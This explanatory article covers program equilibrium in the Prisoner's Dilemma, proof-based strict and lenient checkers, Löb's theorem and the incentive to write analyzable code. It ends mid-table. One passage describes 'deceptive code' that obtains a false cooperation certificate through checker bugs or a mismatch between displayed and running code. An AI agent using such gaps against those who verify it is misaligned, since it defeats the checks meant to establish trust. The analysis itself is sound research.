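# Incentives to write analyzable code when cooperation depends on analysis

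## Programs that read each other's code, and analyses that end in "unknown"

In a program game, each player submits a computer program, the programs read each other's source code, and each program then chooses an action. Game theorists study these games under the name of open-source game theory because open code lets players check each other's promises. For example, a program can cooperate on the condition that the other program cooperates too. Program games can model trading software and AI agents, and some researchers extend them to institutions by treating a company's bylaws as its code.

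A program that analyzes another program's code may not find out what that code will do, but it must still choose an action. If it refuses to cooperate whenever it has no answer, an author who values cooperation has a reason to write code that others can analyze. The strength of that reason depends on how many opponents refuse, on the game and on the quality of the analysis.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

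The standard test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). Each cell gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
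|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 2 | S = −1 |
| **Defect** | T = 3 | P = 0 |

Defection earns one point more than cooperation whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 0 instead of −1 against a defector). If both players defect for this reason, each gets 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

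In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma choose programs instead of actions. Player 1 submits a program p and player 2 a program q. The program p takes the text of q as input and returns C or D, and q does the same with the text of p. The players then receive the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs for those two actions. A pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Every program has to return an action, so Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, in which all programs halt. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, allows programs that may run forever and treats such a run as a default action, such as D.

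Two programs that ignore their input and always defect still form an equilibrium here. What the open code adds is a second kind of equilibrium, in which both players cooperate. Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares texts:

```
def ExactCopy(opp):
    if opp == my_own_source:
        return C
    return D
```

If both players submit ExactCopy, the texts match and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium with full cooperation in a game played only once. A program can hold a copy of its own source; such self-reproducing programs are called quines. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to papers by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s, before the term "program equilibrium" existed.

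ExactCopy compares the text of the two programs, so a trivial edit can prevent cooperation. If player 2 adds one blank at the end of the file or renames `opp` to `other`, the programs still work the same way and their authors still have the same intentions, but the comparison fails on both sides, both programs defect and each player gets 0. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two exact-copy programs that defect on each other because one is in C++ and the other in Python. An author could add a list of acceptable variants, but it would cover only the variants that the author had thought of. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect on each other over formatting differences.

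### Why no checker can settle every case

The natural fix is to judge the other program by what it does instead of by its text. A property of programs is behavioral if it depends only on what a program does when it runs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no procedure can decide a non-trivial behavioral property for every program. "Cooperates when it reads my code" is a non-trivial behavioral property.

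For this one property the reason fits in four lines. Suppose somebody had a procedure, `Oracle(p, q)`, that always halted and always answered correctly whether p cooperates when it reads q. Then anyone could write:

```
def Contrary(opp):
    if Oracle(Contrary, opp) == "cooperates":
        return D
    return C
```

Contrary defects if the answer is "cooperates" and cooperates otherwise. The procedure is wrong about Contrary in both cases, so it cannot exist.

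Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about *every* program in a general-purpose language, but not one that is right about most programs people write, or about all programs in a restricted language. Tennenholtz's loop-free language is restricted in this way, and a reader can find out what any program in it does by following its few possible steps.

Running the opponent to see what it does also doesn't help much in general. A test run works if the opponent halts quickly and ignores the other program. But if the opponent also starts by running its opponent, each program waits for a simulation of the other, which contains a simulation of the first, and so on. Barasz and colleagues give this infinite regress as their reason for working with proofs. A proof is a finite text that a program can check line by line, and it can establish what a piece of code will do without executing it.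 A proof can also be a transcript of a run, so proofs can show anything a test run would have shown.

### Sound analysis and its three verdicts

An analysis is sound if it never certifies a false statement, though it may fail to certify a true one. An analysis that never certifies anything is sound, so the hard part is to be sound and still reach answers often. A sound analysis of whether an opponent cooperates can prove that it cooperates, prove that it defects, or prove neither. Here is a short program for each outcome, with a checker that looks for proofs of up to a million characters.

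```
def Plain(opp):              # verdict: cooperates
    n = length(opp)
    return C

def Hostile(opp):            # verdict: defects
    n = length(opp)
    return D

def Scrambled(opp):          # verdict: unknown
    x = scramble(opp, rounds = 10**9)
    return C if x is even else D
```

Plain and Hostile measure the opponent's text and then ignore the result, and a few lines are enough to prove what each one does. Scrambled runs the opponent's text a billion times through a hash function, a standard routine whose output looks random. An ordinary computer finishes this in minutes, so Scrambled does return an action, and it is always the same one against the same opponent. But a proof that follows the computation round by round needs far more than a million characters, and nobody knows a shortcut. The verdict is therefore "unknown", even though Scrambled's action is fully determined.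 The verdict also depends on the budget, since a checker with room for a proof of many billions of characters could settle the case.

That budget, the greatest length of proof a checker will search for, is usually called k. Whatever the value of k, the checker will return "unknown" for some programs. Duclaux and colleagues show this by constructing, for any k, a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, which soundness rules out. So the search fails and the program defects, but a checker limited to proofs of k symbols cannot prove that it does.

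The example also shows why a failed search must not count as a finding. Failing to find a short proof that the opponent cooperates is a result about the search, and it does not prove that the opponent defects.

Software engineers work with the same three verdicts. At SV-COMP, the yearly Competition on Software Verification, research tools try to prove or refute properties of programs, such as the absence of overflows. The rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* allow the answers TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN, where UNKNOWN covers a tool that cannot decide, crashes, or runs out of time or memory. The organizers treat a wrong answer as much worse than none. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, list 2 points for a correct proof, 1 for a correctly found violation, −16 for a false alarm and −32 for certifying a faulty program, so a tool needs sixteen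 correct proofs to make up for one wrong one. An "unknown" earns 0, according to Beyer (2024) in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*. The equivalent contest for neural networks also gives 0 for "unknown" and deducts 150 points for an incorrect result, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

Real tools differ from the ideal in two ways. First, many can return only one of the two definite verdicts. Abstract interpretation, a common technique, analyzes a simplified model that allows everything the program can do and some things it cannot. If nothing bad happens in the model, nothing bad happens in the program, but something bad in the model may be an artifact of the simplification. According to *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs* (2026), such an analyzer therefore generally cannot justify a FALSE verdict and usually returns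 UNKNOWN instead. It could certify cooperation but would seldom certify defection. Second, some tools give up soundness on purpose. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes a movement for "soundy" analyses, which are sound for most of a programming language but knowingly ignore the features that are hard to analyze, because a fully sound analysis of large programs is often too slow or too imprecise to be useful. The proofs that follow assume full soundness.

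### Two ways to act on "unknown"

A checker that reaches the end of its budget still owes the game an action. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, define two programs that differ in what they do at that point. The strict checker defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates:

```
def Strict(opp):             # with proof budget k
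    if some proof of at most k characters shows
       "opp cooperates when it reads Strict":
        return C
    return D
```

The lenient checker cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects:

```
def Lenient(opp):            # with proof budget k
    if some proof of at most k characters shows
       "opp defects when it reads Lenient":
        return D
    return C
```

The literature calls the strict checker DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and the lenient one CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Without the bound k on proof length, a checker might never stop. Oesterheld notes that the unbounded strict checker, which many papers use for convenience, is for this reason not a computer program in the usual sense. The checkers in Critch and colleagues' work try all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order. This is too slow to be practical,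 but their results don't depend on the order, and a practical version would search more cleverly.

In an example from the same paper, the budget determines how the lenient checker fares against a program that always defects. With k = 10, no proof of defection fits into ten characters, so the checker cooperates and scores −1. With k = 1,000,000,000, it finds the short proof and defects, and both programs score 0.

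Each checker has one guarantee, which holds for every opponent and every budget. Below, exploiting an opponent means defecting while it cooperates.

The strict checker is never exploited (Proposition 3.2 of Critch and colleagues). It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. The proof system is sound, so the opponent does cooperate and the checker never receives the payoff −1.

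**The lenient checker never exploits its opponent**, meaning it never takes 3 points from a cooperator (their Proposition 3.1). It defects only after finding a proof that the opponent defects against it, and since the proof system is sound, the opponent really does defect.

Neither proof depends on how good the checker is at finding proofs. A strict checker with a tiny budget is as safe as one with an enormous budget, but it cooperates less often. Each guarantee has a drawback when the verdict is "unknown". If Scrambled plays C, the strict checker still defects, collecting 3 and leaving the author of Scrambled with −1, so a program that cannot be a victim can still harm a well-meaning one. If Scrambled plays D, the lenient checker cooperates and gets the −1 itself. Against opponents it can analyze, either checker answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, at least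 if the opponent is as simple as Plain or Hostile. The result is harder to predict when checkers face each other. Two strict ones with large budgets cooperate, while two lenient ones defect.

### Analyzable, obfuscated and deceptive code

Code is analyzable, for a given checker, if the checker can establish the relevant behavior within its budget. Analyzable code can still behave badly. Hostile is as analyzable as a program can be, and both checkers defect against it. Being analyzable is also different from being easy for a person to read. Duclaux and colleagues discuss a program of a few lines that cooperates with everybody except the lenient checker, which it recognizes by its text. The program therefore cooperates with the strict checker at every budget, but it does so because its own search finds nothing. Whether the strict checker can prove that failure within the same budget k is an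 open question in logic. Depending on the answer, the strict checker either cooperates with this short, harmless-looking program or defects against it.

Obfuscated code is code written to make the analysis end in "unknown". Scrambled would be obfuscated if its author had added the billion rounds for that purpose. Obfuscation only hides the program's action, so an obfuscated program may cooperate or defect. An "unknown" verdict does not prove that the code was obfuscated. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives large neural networks as an example of programs for which it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output, and the people who train them do not make them opaque in order to win a Prisoner's Dilemma.

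With deceptive code, by contrast, the checker certifies that the program cooperates, but the program defects. Proposition 3.2 rules this out if the proof system is sound and the proof concerns the program that later runs. Deceptive code therefore needs a gap, such as a bug in the proof checker, a difference between the displayed code and the code that runs, or behavior the opponent can't see. Duclaux and colleagues call a change of this last kind an undetectable deviation. An author facing a strict checker might look for such a gap because an obfuscated defector gets 0, while a defector with a false certificate gets 3.

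## What strict and lenient checkers do when they meet

A strict checker cooperates with Plain, but Plain also cooperates with Hostile and gets −1, so an author who wants protection would rather submit a strict checker. If strict checkers always defected against each other, they would cooperate only with programs that any defector can exploit, and authors would gain little from writing such programs. The strength of the incentive to write analyzable code therefore depends on whether two strict checkers cooperate.

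### The apparent deadlock

Suppose both players submit Strict with the same budget k. Each copy then searches for a proof that Strict cooperates when it reads Strict, and returns C only if it finds one. It seems such a proof would have to show that the other copy finds a proof, which would require showing that the first copy finds a proof, and so on. No text of k characters can hold an endless chain, so both searches should fail and both programs should defect.

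Most people reason this way about the problem. Critch and colleagues posed it to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members over several presentations, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect. Critch reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got it wrong at first, himself included. Some predicted cooperation, but for the invalid reason that cooperating would be better for both programs.

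Solving the game for small budgets and working upward, as game theorists do with repeated games, doesn't settle what two copies of Strict do, because Strict with budget k acts on what it proves about Strict with budget k. Only one outcome actually occurs, even though "a proof exists and both cooperate" and "no proof exists and both defect" are each consistent, because the programs are deterministic and their searches end. Both cooperate, since a short proof exists.

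### Löb's theorem

The explanation starts from a theorem about formal proof systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so such a system can express claims about programs and about its own proofs. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if the system proves "if p is provable, then p is true", it also proves p.

Logicians often read Löb's theorem as a limit on what a system can prove about its own soundness. Suppose the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, is false. If a system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the hypothesis, and so prove a falsehood. A sound system therefore cannot prove this conditional for any false sentence, however obvious the conditional looks.

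Let p be the statement that two strict checkers cooperate with each other. If a proof of p exists, each checker will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. This follows from the checkers' source code, so the proof system can prove that if p is provable, then p is true. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves p, so both checkers find a proof and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues proved this in 2014 for strict checkers without a budget, which they call FairBot. Levine (2026) gives the argument in a few lines in *Math for AI safety* and calls the result "deeply surprising". The result does not yet cover checkers with a budget.

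### The version with a budget

A checker that stops after k characters needs a short, valid proof, which the bounded version of the theorem provides. Prov(n, A) means that A has a proof of at most n characters, and p(k) is any sentence that mentions the number k.

```
If the system proves:        for every k,  Prov(k, p(k)) → p(k)
then, for some threshold K,
the system also proves:      for every k > K,  p(k)
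```

For strict checkers, p(k) is the statement "Strict with budget k cooperates when it reads itself". The hypothesis follows from the code as before. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and the next line returns C. One proof of the hypothesis covers all values of k.

The rest of the argument needs a sentence that refers to itself. A sentence can do this in much the same way as a program can hold a copy of its own source, by describing how to build its own text. Call the sentence ψ(k):

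```
ψ(k)  is equivalent to  [ Prov(√k, ψ(k)) → p(k) ]
```

ψ(k) is the sentence "if this sentence has a proof of at most √k characters, then the checkers cooperate". The square root is a convenient choice, since the argument only requires an inner budget that grows faster than log k and more slowly than k.

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters. One can then write out, inside the system, a check that this proof is valid. Critch and colleagues assume that the check is at most e times as long as the proof, for some constant e, so it takes at most e·√k characters.
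2. Now join the proof of ψ(k), the definition of ψ(k) and the check from step 1. By the definition, if ψ(k) holds and has a short proof, then p(k) holds. The joined text is therefore a proof of p(k), and it has about (1 + e)·√k characters plus a few for writing down the number k. For large k, this is less than k.
3. So p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. By the hypothesis, p(k) is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k) is true. But that is just what ψ(k) states. The three steps are therefore a proof of ψ(k), and the same text works for every large k.
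5. To get a proof for one particular k, add a line that inserts the number. In binary this takes about log k characters, so the whole proof fits into √k characters once k is large enough. Now ψ(k) is true and has a short proof, so p(k) follows.

The gap between the numbers in step 5 widens quickly as the budget grows. A budget of a billion takes 30 binary digits to write, while its square root is about 31,600. The complete argument for p(k) also has a fixed length apart from the digits of k, so it fits into the budget once k is large enough. Both checkers then find a proof and cooperate, and each gets 2.

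The proof avoids the regress because it never follows the other program's search. It uses only the fact that the program cooperates if a short enough proof exists. Critch and colleagues still find this explanation somewhat unsatisfying because ψ is hard to relate to the programs. They conjecture that a proof could skip ψ and refer directly to itself ("this is a proof that we cooperate, therefore we cooperate"), and they list this as an open problem.

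Only Step 1 places a demanding condition on the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in their own system, the length of a check inside the system grows at most as the 16th power of the length of the proof. This is weaker than assuming that the check is at most e times as long as the proof, but the argument still works if the inner budget is reduced from √k to (log k)². The check then takes on the order of (log k)³² characters, which grows more slowly than k.

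Two strict checkers with large budgets also form a program equilibrium. If one player switches to another program that cooperates, that player gets at most 2. If the new program defects, Strict defects too, because Strict is never exploited, and the player gets 0.

### Cooperation between different programs

Two identical programs could have cooperated by comparing texts, as ExactCopy does, so the proof-based result matters more for programs that differ. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* also has a theorem for any two programs that are fair in the following sense. A fair program cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. The proof can have at most k characters, plus an allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's code, because proofs about longer programs are longer. If checking a proof takes a length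 proportional to the proof, an allowance of 7 times the square of the opponent's length is enough. Any two fair programs cooperate once both budgets are above some threshold, even if their budgets and programming languages differ.

Strict checkers also cooperate with some programs that require a weaker proof. Critch and colleagues define a checker that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". For large budgets, two such programs cooperate with each other and with Strict. A randomized variant cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two copies meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% for q = 0.95. So the program needs a proof about the probability that its opponent cooperates, not certainty that it will.

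### Two lenient checkers defect

When their budgets are large, two lenient checkers defect against each other, even though each defects only against opponents that it has proved to defect. Many readers of Critch and colleagues' work had expected lenient checkers to reach mutual cooperation more easily than strict ones.

The proof is the same as before, except that p(k) is now the sentence "Lenient with budget k defects when it reads itself". If this sentence has a proof of at most k characters, Lenient's search finds it and the next line returns D. The hypothesis of the bounded theorem therefore holds, and a short proof of defection exists. Both programs find it and defect, and each gets 0. The prediction that the search runs out is wrong here too, although in this case running out would have led to cooperation.

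Both results reverse when budgets are very small, because no proof fits and every checker plays its default. Two strict checkers then defect, and two lenient ones cooperate. A larger budget can therefore turn cooperation between lenient checkers into defection, even though neither would have exploited the other.

The same mechanism affects a program that Critch and colleagues designed to preempt exploitation. The program defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program once its budget is large enough, even against one that always cooperates. Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate with that opponent and marked the question as easy. A proof that the program defects would also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the "if" part would be false. The program's search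 would then succeed, and it would defect. Since a proof of its defection would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, whatever the opponent does.

### Strict against lenient

Critch and colleagues left the mixed pairing as an open problem. They conjectured that Strict defects and Lenient cooperates, written (D,C) with Strict's action first. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they play opposite actions, and (D,C) is the only such outcome in which Strict is not exploited. But nobody had shown that their shared proof checker treats the letters C and D alike, so proofs about cooperation might have been shorter than proofs about defection.

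Duclaux and colleagues close this gap by choosing a proof system in which the two letters are interchangeable. It consists of Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for C and one for D, an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which, and the same axiom with the symbols exchanged. Exchanging C and D on every line of a proof leaves the arithmetical axioms unchanged, because they don't contain these symbols, and turns the extra axiom into its exchanged version, which is also in the system. Every logical step remains valid, so the result is a proof of the exchanged sentence. It is exactly as long as the original because length is the number of symbols.

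Swapping C and D everywhere in Strict's source code, including in the sentence it tries to prove, gives Lenient's source code. But sentences in the system refer to programs by number, and swapping two symbols does not change a number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name partly out of the two symbols, so that the swap turns Strict's name into Lenient's.

Strict searches for a proof of "Lenient cooperates when it reads Strict", and Lenient searches for a proof of "Strict defects when it reads Lenient". The exchange turns each sentence into the other, so if one has a proof of at most k characters, the other does too. The searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, Strict would cooperate while Lenient defects, which is impossible because Strict is never exploited. So both searches fail and both programs play their defaults: Strict defects and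 gets 3, and Lenient cooperates and gets −1.

This holds for every budget k. Both sentences are true, but neither has a proof of at most k characters. Raising k doesn't help, because it also changes the programs that the sentences are about. Strict therefore never detects that Lenient cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues claim the theorem only for their own proof system. In a system that sets C to 0 and D to 1, an exchanged proof might be longer than the original, and the argument would not work as it stands. The theorem also requires equal budgets, because the exchange turns Strict with budget k into Lenient with the same budget. If the budgets differ, soundness still prevents Lenient from exploiting Strict, but the argument doesn't determine which of the other outcomes occurs.

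### What the Lean proof covers

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand, as the program that always defects shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their results in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so readers do not have to trust the agents.

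Readers still have to trust that the definitions describe the intended programs and proofs. Duclaux and colleagues reduce what readers must trust to ten definitions, on top of an existing Lean library for logic. About 96,000 lines of the formalization prove the polynomial bound on the length of checks inside the system. With that bound proved, the cooperation of two strict checkers no longer rests on an assumption about proof lengths, at least in this system. The formalization covers all 78 pairings among twelve programs and settles 69 of them. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

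### What this implies for the default

The table lists the payoff to the program on the left when both checkers have the same large budget. It uses the payoffs from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | against Plain | against Hostile | against Strict | against Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Lenient** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Strict never does worse than Lenient here, and it does better against both checkers. Strict checkers and obfuscated programs that defect both exploit the benefit of the doubt that Lenient gives. Two lenient checkers fail to cooperate with each other, and they are not in equilibrium, because either author could raise their payoff from 0 to 3 by submitting Strict instead.

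When Strict meets Lenient, the strict default leaves the lenient program's author with −1 points. The two authors together get 2, although mutual cooperation would have given them 4. The lenient author can get 2 by switching to Strict, so authors have an incentive to write strict checkers.

Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions should likewise move from lenient-like policies to strict-like ones before revealing their inner workings. Otherwise, two institutions that cooperate only because they don't understand each other could start to expect defection once they understand each other, and defect as a result. This is an analogy, since institutions do not search for formal proofs, and Critch and colleagues offer no case in which this happened.

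### Searches that nobody can run

These outcomes come from theorems about what the programs would return, and nobody has found them by running the programs. The alphabetical search that Critch and colleagues define draws on about 100 printable characters, so there are 10⁴⁰ candidates for a proof of only 20 characters. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10²³ years, and real proofs are much longer.

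The strict checker's guarantee doesn't depend on this idealized search. The theorem about Strict and Lenient holds for every budget, but it assumes that each search would find any proof that fits within the budget. A checker with a heuristic search could miss proofs about cooperation more often than proofs about defection, and the exchange argument would not apply to it.

Cooperation between strict checkers has the most demanding requirements. The budget has to exceed the threshold, and the search has to reach the proof. Nobody has calculated the threshold, and the polynomial bound of Duclaux and colleagues doesn't show that it is small enough to be practical. With an inner budget of (log k)² and all constants set to 1, the check in step 1 fits into k characters only if (log k)³² is less than k, which for large budgets means that k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. A result that holds "for large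 k" may therefore not apply at any usable budget, although the bound is loose and a much shorter proof may exist.

Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. He suggests that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much proof search is enough for cooperation, whereas the current argument shows only that cooperation is possible. He refers to a "repaired" version of the cooperation argument and asks for a proof that the bounded theorem's growth condition holds inside one specific system. As a first step, he proposes running bounded proof searches for two simple programs in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

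The other obstacle, the search itself, may be easier to remove, since the theorems hold whatever order the programs try candidate proofs in. Critch and colleagues point out that both programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the proof of mutual cooperation first. But this proof depends on details of both programs, so a checker that meets unfamiliar code would still have to adapt it. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two strict checkers with a heuristic search, written for an existing proof assistant, could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer, and they ask how much the two implementations could differ before this stops working.

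## Why refusing on "unknown" rewards analyzable code, and how many opponents must refuse

An author who expects to meet strict checkers loses their cooperation by submitting code that they cannot analyze. Critch and colleagues draw an incentive from this in a short list of the strict checker's properties. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Opponents defect when their analysis ends in "unknown".
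2. Their cooperation is worth more to the author than anything obfuscated code could earn.
3. The author can write code that these opponents are able to analyze, at a bearable cost.

An author who wants a high payoff will then write analyzable code. The first premise holds by definition for strict checkers. Critch and colleagues do not quantify the gains and costs in the other two premises or say how many opponents must be strict.

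They make two further claims about who gets rewarded. First, programs made of "spaghetti code", a programmers' term for tangled code, get no reward from strict checkers that cannot analyze them efficiently, even if the programs would have cooperated. Second, strict checkers reward programs that themselves reward legible cooperation, meaning cooperation that the other side can verify. Suppose an author submits a program that cooperates with anyone whose cooperation it can prove. Strict cooperates with this program, by the same theorem that makes two strict checkers cooperate, so the author can require proof from others without losing Strict's cooperation. An author who submits ExactCopy gets 0 from Strict, because ExactCopy defects against every program whose text differs from its own.

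Strict checkers reward provable cooperation, and readable code is only a means to it. The argument therefore applies to authors willing to cooperate with strict checkers. Authors who intend to defect get 0 from Strict whether or not their code is readable, unless they manage to write deceptive code, which would earn 3 and violate the second premise.

### Rice's theorem and the author's choice

Rice's theorem is compatible with the third premise because it rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. An author has to submit only one program and can look for one with a short proof. The theorem allows every author in a population to do this.

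For example, if Scrambled happens to cooperate with Strict, its author can delete the scrambling and return C. The new program still cooperates with Strict, and the proof is only a few lines long.

Rewriting is harder if the program has to treat different opponents differently. One example is DBot, which Duclaux and colleagues study. DBot runs its opponent against Hostile and plays the opposite move, so it exploits programs that cooperate with Hostile and cooperates with programs that defect against Hostile. Strict defects against Hostile, so DBot cooperates with Strict. To certify this, Strict has to prove that its own search for a proof of Hostile's cooperation fails. Whether such a proof fits into the same budget k is the open question in logic mentioned earlier. If it doesn't, the verdict on DBot is "unknown", Strict defects, and DBot's author gets −1 even though DBot cooperates and is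 only a few lines long.

Proving that a search succeeds only requires showing what it finds, but proving that it fails requires ruling out every candidate, and there may be no shortcut. An author who wants an analyzable program should therefore let its cooperation follow from something the program finds or computes in a few steps, and never from a search that finds nothing. Length also matters, because in the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to name the program. A program too long for the opponent's budget gets "unknown" whatever it does.

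How hard code is to analyze also depends on the checker. Renaming every variable defeats ExactCopy but not a checker that follows the code's logic. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on language models. They collected 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. In one version, they stripped the comments and replaced all names with meaningless strings. The accuracy of the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, fell only from 87.6% to 84.2%. Weaker models lost more accuracy. Qwen 2.5 Coder, without step-by-step reasoning, dropped from 68.5% to 49.8%.

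The test used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since, so this easy kind of obfuscation is probably even less effective today. But because predictions aren't proofs, a program that cooperated whenever a model with 84% accuracy predicted cooperation would sometimes cooperate with defectors, and it would lose the strict checker's guarantee.

### The critical share

How common strict checkers have to be depends on the payoffs, and a simple illustration shows how. Suppose that a share q of the opponents are strict checkers and the rest are unconditional cooperators like Plain. An author chooses between two programs:

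- an obfuscated program that defects against everybody;
- an analyzable program that cooperates with anyone it can prove to cooperate, such as Strict itself.

The author of an analyzable program loses c points per game to extra work or lower speed. Even then, a strict opponent reaches "unknown" with probability f, the innocent failure rate, and both programs defect.

The obfuscated program earns T from each unconditional cooperator and P from each strict checker. The analyzable program earns R from each unconditional cooperator. It earns R from a strict checker if the analysis succeeds and P if the analysis fails.

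```
obfuscated defector:   (1 − q)·T + q·P
analyzable program:    (1 − q)·R + q·[(1 − f)·R + f·P] − c
```

The analyzable program does better if what it gains from strict checkers exceeds what the defector takes from the others, plus the cost:

```
q·(1 − f)·(R − P)  >  (1 − q)·(T − R) + c
```

Solving for q gives the critical share:

```
q* = (T − R + c) / [ (T − R) + (1 − f)·(R − P) ]
```

With the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, the numerator is 1 + c and the denominator is 1 + 2(1 − f). If analyzable code costs nothing and never fails, q* is 1/3. With c = 0.2 and f = 0.1, q* is 1.2/2.8, or about 0.43.

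| | f = 0 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c = 0** | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| **c = 0.2** | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| **c = 0.5** | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

When c equals (1 − f)(R − P), which is 1.8 points for f = 0.1, the critical share is 1. If c is higher, the third premise fails, because the author does better with the obfuscated defector even if every opponent is strict.

The threshold also depends on the payoffs and on which cooperative program the author submits. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use the traditional values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, for which q* is 1/2 with c = f = 0. An author who submits Plain instead of Strict gets −1 rather than 0 whenever an innocent failure occurs, which raises the threshold from 0.43 to 0.44 in the example above.

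Opponents that always defect do not affect the comparison, because both programs earn 0 from them. The result therefore depends on the ratio of strict checkers to unconditional cooperators. With c = f = 0, the analyzable program does better if there is more than one strict checker for every two unconditional cooperators.

Obfuscation also doesn't raise a defector's payoff in this illustration. Hostile, which defects openly, would get 3 from Plain and 0 from Strict, the same as the obfuscated defector. Hiding the defection helps only against lenient checkers, which defect against Hostile but cooperate with a program they can't analyze.

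Suppose all opponents who are not strict are lenient. The obfuscated defector gets 3 from each lenient opponent. But Strict also gets 3 from a lenient checker with the same budget, at least in the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, and it gets 2 from other strict checkers, where the obfuscated defector gets 0. With c = f = 0, Strict is the better choice if any positive share of opponents is strict. With c = 0.2 and f = 0.1, that share must exceed 0.2/1.8, or about 11%. This gives authors a reason to write analyzable code, partly because Strict exploits the lenient programs, but many of the games don't end in mutual cooperation.

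### A population of eight programs

The critical share comes from a choice between two programs against a fixed set of opponents. In a population, authors can switch to whatever earns more, and the set of opponents changes as they do. Duclaux and colleagues study such a population with eight programs and the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1. Four of them are Plain, Hostile, Strict and Lenient. The other four run their opponent against a test program and react to the result:

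| Program | What it plays |
|---|---|
| **TitForTatBot** | the action that the opponent plays against Plain |
| **DBot** | the opposite of what the opponent plays against Hostile |
| **OBot** | C if the opponent cooperates with both Plain and Hostile, otherwise D |
| **EBot** | D if the opponent cooperates with Hostile; otherwise C if it cooperates with Plain or with a program that mirrors its opponent |

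Duclaux and colleagues take the outcomes of all pairings from their Lean proofs. Two pairings, Strict against DBot and Strict against EBot, depend on the open question about proofs of failed searches. In their main analysis, they assume that Strict doesn't find a proof in these pairings and defects.

They then compute all equilibria in which each author chooses one of the eight programs or picks among them at random. The equilibria are the mixtures of 21 corner points, which fall into three groups:

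- In 16 of them, all games end in mutual cooperation and everyone gets 2. Each author uses Strict alone or combines it with Plain, TitForTatBot or both.
- In one, the authors use Plain half of the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Mutual cooperation occurs in 11 of 18 games, and each author gets 1.5 on average.
- In four, everybody defects and gets 0.

Strict is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each author uses it with probability at least 1/9. This minimum is below the critical share of 1/3 because TitForTatBot also defects against Hostile.

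The next table shows why by listing what a newcomer would get from each of Plain, TitForTatBot and Strict. In a fully cooperative population of these three, every member gets 2.

| Newcomer | from Plain | from TitForTatBot | from Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
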